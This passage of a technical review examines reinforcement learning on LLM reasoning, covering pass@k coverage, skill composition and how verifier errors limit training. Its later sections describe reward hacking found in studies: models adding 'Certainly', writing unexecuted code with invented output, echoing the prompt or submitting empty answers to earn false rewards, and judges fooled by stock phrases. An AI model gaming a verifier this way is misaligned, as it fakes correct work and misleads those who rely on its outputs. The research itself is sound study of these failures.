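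Anyone who had stopped the run 400 steps after the switch would have reported a ceiling below 1%. The result is also a clear counterexample, at least for $k = 128$, to the idea that the base model's pass@k limits what training can achieve. However, it depended on partial credit, which is harder to give in mathematics than in code because someone has to grade the intermediate steps. The puzzles also come from a single generator, so one procedure may solve them all.

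Tests of transfer gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training separately on rotating containers and rotating objects helped with problems where both rotated at once, although performance fell as the problems became more complex. Problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path, remained hard.

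### Combining skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues proposed that coverage can also grow when a model learns to combine skills it already has. They first taught a model individual functions that transform text strings, without showing it combinations of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to apply one function to the output of another, and the ability carried over to new combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same 24 functions and finds that reinforcement learning improves accuracy at several depths of nesting, even though only the final string earns a reward.

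Two other studies support the idea. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate solutions to combined problems scored 10.5% on the hardest test of generalisation. A copy that first learned the separate skills and then trained with reinforcement learning scored 36.9%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The trained model handled more numbers than it had practised on and tree shapes it had not seen, but it learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones and remained unreliable on some of the latter.

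The evidence from mathematics is less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem required two skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of three to five short algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped only if the model had first trained by imitating solutions to two-part chains. Otherwise the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part.

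Part of the disagreement comes from what the models practised. The *OMEGA* training set excluded problems that needed both skills, so combining them never earned a reward. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Two results don't fit this explanation. Practice on separate skills was enough in the bouncing-ball result, and the model in *Select and Improve* practised on chains and still learned nothing.

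### Teaching at the edge of what a model can solve

If the obstacle is a lack of correct attempts, a few outside examples might remove it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of three training rounds has three stages:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to every training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to get one right.
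2. Ask a teacher model for worked solutions to 10 problems that the model solves only rarely and 10 that it just fails to solve, and train the model to imitate them.
3. Run GRPO on a mix of problems that keeps enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

On average, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Across the five models, the number of test problems still unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, which leaves 312, so the other 38 must be problems that only the base models solved.

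The ordinary training in this comparison looks weak. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH500 from 17.7% to 24.0%, whereas Yue and colleagues more than doubled the same base model's score. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary training beat the curriculum at 256 attempts on two of the three tests. The main comparison also has no model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Distillation alone can widen the range of problems a model solves, so Cai and colleagues show that combining it with reinforcement learning works, but not how much of the gain comes from the rewards.

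### What changes at the level of a single move

It is hard to tell from final answers how training changes the steps of a solution. Chess puzzles make this easier to study because each position has one correct move and a short list of legal alternatives. Shen and colleagues estimated how likely their models were to choose each legal move by averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces per puzzle. They compared these probabilities before and after reinforcement learning.

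They first tested whether training simply exaggerates the model's existing preferences. If it did, the new probability of each move would be proportional to the old one raised to a single power $\alpha$ greater than 1. The estimated power did increase during training, but the formula fitted only moderately well and the best $\alpha$ differed a lot between positions. They then sorted the changes into categories, the main three being:

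- **Amplification of the correct move:** it was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- **Tail discovery:** the correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- **Amplification of a wrong move:** the correct move stayed outside the top three, and the wrong move that the model preferred became more likely.

On easy puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves. Both of the other categories became more common as the puzzles got harder.

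Such gains and losses can raise pass@1 yet cancel out in pass@16. In the experiments, pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. The smallest model, with 20 million parameters, improved sharply at the start of training and then more slowly.

The term "tail discovery" overstates the finding, because a move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The finding shows that training can make rarely chosen moves more likely, but not that it can find moves the model would never have chosen.

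In their written reasoning, the models also considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves. However, they did not look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### The same training in two directions

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B with the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem. Each cell gives the score before and after training, in percent. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move boxes to their targets.

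| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

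On mathematics, pass@1 always rose and pass@1024 fell in five of six cases. On BoxNet, coverage grew for both models, even though Gemma's pass@1 fell. Gemma solved 14 BoxNet problems it had never solved before, one of them in 749 of 1,024 attempts. But it became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve, and lost more correct answers there than it gained on the new ones.

The AIME changes are weak evidence of gains or losses. Qwen lost two problems on AIME 2024 and gained two on AIME 2025, but three of the four changes depend on between one and three correct answers out of 1,024. The BoxNet gains are much larger, and some losses are also too large to be sampling noise. A second Qwen model, which also trained on 5,000 coding problems, failed all 1,024 attempts at a CodeContests problem that the base model had solved 375 times, because all its programs ran out of time. Adding the coding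 problems raised this model's pass@1 on CodeContests to 31.6% but lowered its pass@1024 to 60.5%, below the base model's.

For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from Qwen before and after mathematics training. One language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped similar strategies, and another checked its work. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used the same binary search all 16 times.

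Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain strategies missing from the first, and the share of answers using them would be a useful baseline for the 12.7%.

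### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with the same simplified model from which they derived their scaling laws. For a problem $x$, a strategy $z$ from the fixed library and an answer $y$, it is

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_w(y \mid x, z)$$

On a new problem $x'$, each training problem $x_i$ in effect votes for the strategies that work on it. The weight of its vote, $c(x', x_i)$, measures how similar the two problems look to the model. The strategies with the highest total are

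$$S(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ works on } x_i]$$

After endless training with a vanishingly small KL penalty, the model uses only strategies in $S(x')$, in the same proportions as the base model did. If $M(x')$ is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, the chance of choosing one of them becomes

$$\frac{\pi_0(S(x') \cap M(x') \mid x')}{\pi_0(S(x') \mid x')}$$

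where $\pi_0$ is the base model. This chance falls to zero if no strategy in $S(x')$ works on the new problem, and it can rise a great deal if the base model wasted most of its attempts on strategies outside $S(x')$.

Their coverage theorem says when losses or gains dominate a benchmark. It assumes that a suitable strategy always leads to a correct answer. For a budget of $N$ attempts and a share $\alpha$ of the problems, with $N > \ln(4/\alpha)$:

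- **Coverage shrinks** if training removes every working strategy on at least a share $\alpha$ of the problems, and the base model's success rate was at or below $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ on at most $\alpha/4$ of them. Pass@$N$ then falls by more than $\alpha/2$.
- **Coverage grows** if the base model's success rate was at or below $1/(4N)$ on at least a share $\alpha$ of the problems, and the trained model's is at or below $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ on at most $\alpha/4$. Pass@$N$ then rises by more than $\alpha/4$.

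Suppose the library has three strategies. A and B work on every training problem, and C works on half of them. The training problems are all equally similar to the test problems, which come in three types. Training then eliminates C.

| Type | Base model's choice of A / B / C | Works | Success rate before → after | Pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% / 5% / 45% | A | 50% → 90.9% | 100% → 100% |
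| Lost | 68% / 30% / 2% | C | 2% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Rare | 0.02% / 0.01% / 99.97% | B | 0.01% → 33.3% | 9.7% → 100% |

Two hypothetical benchmarks each have 100 problems, 82 of which are common. The first also has 15 lost problems and 3 rare ones, while the second has 3 lost and 15 rare.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 lost, 3 rare | 41.3% → 75.5% | 97.3% → 85.0% |
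| 3 lost, 15 rare | 41.1% → 79.5% | 86.5% → 97.0% |

A researcher testing the same trained model would conclude that reinforcement learning narrows what it can solve if they used only the first benchmark, and widens it if they used only the second. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the theorem guarantees a fall of more than 7.5 points on the first and a rise of more than 3.75 on the second. The actual changes are a fall of 12.3 points and a rise of 10.5.

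The example also shows that solving more problems need not mean gaining new abilities. On the rare problems, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 100%, but the model could already use strategy B before training and chose it once in 10,000 attempts. The theorem does not prove that real gains happen this way, because its fixed library of strategies excludes new ones by assumption. Still, a higher pass@1024 alone can't show that a model has gained a new ability. Even the jump in DELTA could come from a procedure that the base model would have produced extremely rarely. Training may still have made those problems solvable in practice for the first time, since a procedure that rare is of little use to someone who can't run enough attempts to find it.

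### Predicting the direction from the base model

If the outcome depends so much on the starting point, it should be possible to predict it by testing the base model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each step of the solution when someone tells it which step to do. Together they suggest what to expect:

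| Full solutions | Separate steps | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Reliable | Raises pass@1 more than pass@k at large $k$ |
| Rare or absent | Reliable | Can widen coverage if the model ever finds a correct combination; otherwise needs examples or partial credit |
| Rare or absent | Unreliable | Little gain until the model learns the missing steps |

A model that produces full solutions but fails on the separate steps is probably solving the problem in some other way, or the test of the steps is faulty.

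Qu tested the idea on two operations that change a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem applied two to four operations, using both F and G at least once. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then ran the same GRPO procedure on each version, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table gives the pass@64 percentage on 150 test problems before and after reinforcement learning.

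| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

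All nine versions that solved at least one test problem before training improved, and eight of the nine that solved none did not. The exception was the Gemma model that knew F and G separately. Qu later found that it could solve 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start, and the 150 test problems were too few to reveal such rare successes.

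This framework makes sense of the conflict between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve*. In both, the model knew the separate skills, and the difference may be whether it ever combined them correctly by chance during training. The framework also reconciles the studies of skill combination with Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested models that could already produce full solutions. Reinforcement learning has much less room to widen coverage in such models than on tasks like BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeds. Earlier training matters as well. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning straight after part of pretraining raised pass@k at large $k$, while the usual order, with an imitation stage in between, mainly sharpened the model's existing preferences.

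Measuring each step separately added less than Qu's framework suggests. The models that learned F and 300 combinations still failed almost every test of G by itself, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved under reinforcement learning. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does. The experiments also use three small models and a task with only two known steps, whereas a problem in ordinary mathematics may have many valid solutions, and people may disagree about what its steps are.

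## How verifier errors limit what training can reach

A program can grade Qu's string puzzles without error because each has exactly one correct output. Grading most mathematics and code is more error-prone. A verifier may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", or accept a program that fails on an untested input. Such errors distort the measured pass rate and can change what the model learns.

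### What an imperfect verifier measures

Let $f$ be the verifier's false-positive rate, as a share of wrong answers, and $g$ its false-negative rate, as a share of correct answers. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, its measured pass rate $m$ is

$$m = (1-g)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-f-g)\,p$$

A model that is always right scores $1-g$, the verifier limit, and a model that is always wrong scores $f$. The difference between these scores is $J = 1-f-g$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

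The same factor appears in training. On average, a correct answer earns $1-g$, a wrong one earns $f$, and the group earns $f + Jp$. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which leaves

$$\text{correct: } (1-g) - (f+Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } f - (f+Jp) = -Jp$$

If a fraction $p$ of answers is correct and the verifier is perfect, subtracting the mean reward gives correct answers an advantage of $1-p$ and wrong answers $-p$. Verifier errors multiply both expected advantages by $J$, which is one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change as well. If $p$ is 0.25 and both error rates are 0.1, $J$ is 0.8, which alone would shrink the gap between correct and wrong answers by 20%. After GRPO's division, the gap shrinks by 24%, from 2.31 to 1.75.

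*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one measurement by Cai, Wang and colleagues in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier on the same test rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates, and one invented pair, to the 64.5% ceiling that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their longest run.

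| $f$ | $g$ | $J$ | Score of a perfect model | True pass rate if the verifier reports 64.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 64.5% |
| 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 89.6% | 72.0% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% | 60.6% |
| 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 83.8% | 61.6% |

These numbers are illustrative, because the run used different problems from MATH-500. In the second row, 7.5 of the missing 35.5 points are correct answers that the checker marked wrong, so a fitted ceiling can partly reflect checker errors.

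This cannot be detected from the shape of the curve. If $f$ and $g$ stay constant and the true pass rate follows the log-sigmoid law with asymptote $A_{\text{true}}$, the measured pass rate follows the same law with the same exponent and midpoint, but its asymptote is $f + J A_{\text{true}}$. A longer run would give a more precise estimate of that asymptote but would not separate the model's errors from the verifier's.

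### How often real verifiers err

Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi give rejection rates for correct answers of 7–14% in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. Results also depend heavily on small software settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This is a share of rejections, so it can't be used directly as $g$. If the same share of the answers rejected at the 64.5% ceiling were correct, and every accepted answer was right, the true pass rate would be about 78%.

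Answer-matching programs sometimes accept wrong answers. The audit of configurations found one that accepts answers that are off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or more. Mistakes in the answer key are also common. In HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

Unit tests usually err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because they cover only some inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass@k fell by up to 19–29%. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one study, 61.9% of such tests rejected the reference solution.

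Formal proof doesn't eliminate verifier errors, because software can make mistakes when it translates a problem into Lean, as Bailey and colleagues found. In one system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers are correct.

Language models that act as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, and some are easy to fool. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. But one specialised judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its $J$ of 0.59 is close to the MATH-500 judge's 0.50, though the MATH-500 judge errs mostly by accepting wrong answers.

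### Random errors and the speed of training

If a verifier makes its mistakes at random, a correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one whenever $J$ is positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude from this that random errors slow training without changing where it ends. They model a single question on which the model chooses between correct and wrong kinds of solution. With $u = 1-p$ as the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ as the learning rate and $\sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the simplest version is

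$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $u$ shrinks or grows. If $J$ is positive, $u$ shrinks towards zero and the model ends up always right. If $J$ is zero, $u$ doesn't change on average. If $J$ is negative, $u$ grows and the model ends up always wrong.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps. False negatives cause a slowdown that grows as $u$ shrinks, because $u$ eventually falls as $1/t$ with them and as $1/t^2$ without them. The table gives solutions to the equation for a model that starts at 50% and a verifier with $f = 0$ and $g = 0.104$.

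| True pass rate reached | Share of rejected answers that are correct | Training time compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 1.25 times |
| 99% | 91% | 2.1 times |
| 99.9% | 99% | 5.6 times |

The verifier's error rate is the same in every row. As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so the verifier's mistakes account for a larger share of the rejections and the training signal gets worse. A run with a fixed budget may therefore stop well short of the performance it would eventually reach in theory.

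Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates during training, then measured the true pass rate on 594 held-out problems. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the base model scored 12.8%.

| $J$ | $f$ | $g$ | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
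| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The prediction about the sign of $J$ matched the results very well, as the model's performance barely changed at $J = 0$ and it lost nearly all its ability at $J = -0.1$. The prediction about where training ends up remains untested, because every run with verifier errors finished below the run without them. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

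At $J = 0.3$, false negatives did less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their late-stage rates, but those rates favour the run without false negatives, which did worse. Their equation explains the result better. At a pass rate of 13%, $\sigma$ is 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives, so the first gets a signal more than twice as strong from the same $J$. Above a pass rate of 50%, the run with only false positives would get the stronger signal. The equation assumes large groups, however. With eight answers per problem, most groups in the false-negative run would contain no rewarded answers, which would reduce that run's advantage.

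One well-known result seems to contradict the theory. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, yet Gupta and Joshi report a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have memorised test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another possible explanation is that clipping amplified a style of reasoning the model already had. Researchers haven't settled the cause, which matters for this whole literature because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

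### Fixed budgets and KL penalties

A KL penalty changes the destination itself. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training settles where the pull of the penalty towards the reference model equals the push of the reward:

$$\ln\frac{1-u}{u} - \ln\frac{1-u_{\text{ref}}}{u_{\text{ref}}} = \kappa\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u(1-u)$$

Here $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's chance of a wrong answer, and the constant $\kappa$ measures how strong learning is relative to the penalty. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the penalty would hold a run with a perfect verifier at 90% accuracy. If the verifier rejects 10.4% of correct answers, the run settles at about 86%. If it rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the run settles at about 81%. More training doesn't close these gaps, because the verifier's errors shift the point where learning and the penalty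 balance.

Experiments with random verifier errors give very different results depending on the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes over the data and no clipping. Their models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. In a short test, adding clipping raised the score of the run with errors by about 6 points, so some of the loss probably came from the training setup.

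Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the theory predicts at worst slower learning at that error rate, where $J$ is 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why a model can survive so many flipped questions. If the verifier reverses its verdict on every answer in a group, each advantage changes sign and keeps its size. When this happens to a share $e$ of groups, the expected advantage is

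$$(1-e)A_i + e(-A_i) = (1-2e)A_i$$

At a flip rate of 40%, the signal is a fifth as strong but still points in the right direction. Flipping single answers does more damage than flipping whole groups because it scrambles the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues compared the two on MBPP with Qwen3-8B at a flip rate of 10%. The best validation score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with whole groups flipped, and 0.864 with single answers flipped.

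With whole-group flips, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean run to 1.8 points better. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up in training, so an error on one pass could cancel out on the next, whereas a misprinted answer key produces the same error every time.

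Their runs suggest a possible reason for Llama's collapse. With correct rewards throughout, their Llama 3.1 8B model peaked at 0.658 and finished at 0.505, so it was hard to train stably on this task even without errors. Results may differ with another task and training method, but the flip rate that one model tolerates does not predict what another will tolerate.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

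The mistakes of real verifiers usually depend on what the answer contains, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such systematic errors with random ones on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, planting one kind of verifier error in each run. The table gives the true pass@1 after training, in percent. The base models scored 20.6 and 16.2 at the sampling temperature used in training.

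| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

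Random errors lowered Qwen's score by a few points at most. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, which is more evidence that random errors can lower the result of a run of fixed length. The verifier that penalized a formula marker did almost no harm, because the models stopped using the marker. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated words that triggered errors in the language detector. A false-negative rate measured at the start of training can therefore greatly overstate how much the verifier limits what training can reach.

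The systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so GRPO-style training had almost no reward differences to learn from, and learning stopped. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the models added it and mostly kept their sound working. Qwen could still solve nearly as many problems as after clean training (pass@16 of 90.0% against 91.0%), but it had stopped becoming more reliable. When the trigger was "python", the models began to write code that nobody ran, followed by an invented output.

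Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be right more often than others. They tested this with about 60 three-token phrases, training one OLMo model for each phrase with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four examples show the pattern.

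| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the model found only the more common one. It learned to repeat the prompt, which contains the phrase "reason step by step", without answering. The rarer phrase died out because the model improved at arithmetic before the phrase could spread.

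How often a trigger works also affects whether models learn to exploit it. A trigger that always works earns more reward than an honest attempt that is right 20% of the time. When Egashira and colleagues made "python" work only 80% of the time, Qwen's score began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models never learned the exploit. A plausible explanation is that honest answers eventually earned more reward, since clean training takes both models to a pass rate of around 90%.

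No error rate measured before training would have predicted these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers a verifier accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. The stricter verifier accepted fewer wrong answers than the original and had a higher starting $J$, but training with it produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates.

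The experiments use an artificial task and planted errors, but the broad pattern held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter model. The pattern also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the error involving that word had no effect on it.

Errors that were not deliberately added can have the same effects. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems with a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with language models predicting whether each unit test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. They ran each judge only once,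 so the difference between the judges may be partly due to chance.

False positives don't always lead to exploitation. Training on the original MBPP tests instead of repaired ones raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but held-out accuracy barely changed and the number of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. The model apparently had no easy way to produce more programs that wrongly passed the tests.

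### Error rates that change during training

Most published error rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, but the verifier's inputs change as the model learns. Training favours whatever the verifier accepts, so if a type of wrong answer gets through, the model will produce more of it. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without an answer key and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As a model starts to solve harder problems, more of its correct answers are of the kind that such a verifier most often rejects.

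The direct evidence that verifier errors grow during training comes from rewards that lack a reliable answer key. When a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. In a run that treated the model's most common answer as correct, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. For verifiers that compare answers with a trusted key, Gupta and Joshi regard growing error rates as a hypothesis.

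A changing verifier error rate can also create a false plateau. Suppose the true pass rate rises from 70% to 80% while the false-negative rate rises from 8% to 19.5%, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers. The measured pass rate stays at 64.4%, and a fitted curve would put the ceiling there.

### Errors that move the destination

The theory of Rad and colleagues assumes that the verifier draws a new error each time it checks an answer, but a string-matching program or a unit test gives the same answer the same verdict every time. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how low a performance ceiling this can create. They study rejection sampling, in which a model keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts. The verifier scores each answer and accepts it if the score meets a threshold, which users can raise to make the verifier stricter. The verifier's ROC curve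 plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible threshold.

Raising the threshold costs more attempts and usually improves accuracy, but only up to a point. If $\pi$ is the model's initial chance of answering correctly, and $s$ is the slope of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate approaches zero, the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

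The slope $s$ is how many times more likely the verifier, at its strictest threshold, is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the model starts at 20% accuracy, a verifier with a slope of 10 can raise it to at most 71%, and one with a slope of 100 to at most 96%. The cap disappears if some threshold accepts correct answers and no wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results at low compute generally can't reveal the cap, because two verifiers can perform identically there and differently at higher compute. Similarly, a training curve fitted too early may not reveal where accuracy will level off.

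Rejection sampling involves no training, but Dorner and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the same policy as the penalty shrinks to zero. This result allows a comparison between fixed and random errors. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time and the judge has $f = 0.336$ and $g = 0.162$. If the judge's errors are random, the equation of Rad and colleagues leads to a model that is always right. If they are fixed, training rewards the wrong answers that the judge always accepts as much as the correct ones it accepts, so the best policy under a vanishing penalty is right only $0.838/(0.838+0.336)$ of the time, or 71%.

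Each type of error therefore affects the measured ceiling and the true one differently.

| Error | Measured ceiling | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with $J$ above 0 | $f + J$ times the true one | Unchanged with unlimited training and no KL penalty |
| Rejects a format the model can avoid | Little change | Little change |
| Rejects every answer on some topic | Lower | Possibly lower, because the topic provides no signal |
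| Accepts a type of wrong answer the model can produce | Higher, up to 100% | Lower, sometimes close to zero |

Errors that stay the same throughout training, such as wrong answer keys, can add up. Zhu and Kang (2026), also in the survey, replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced, and pass@k dropped below the base model's for every $k$ above 1. A method for correcting random errors did not help, even when given the true error rate.

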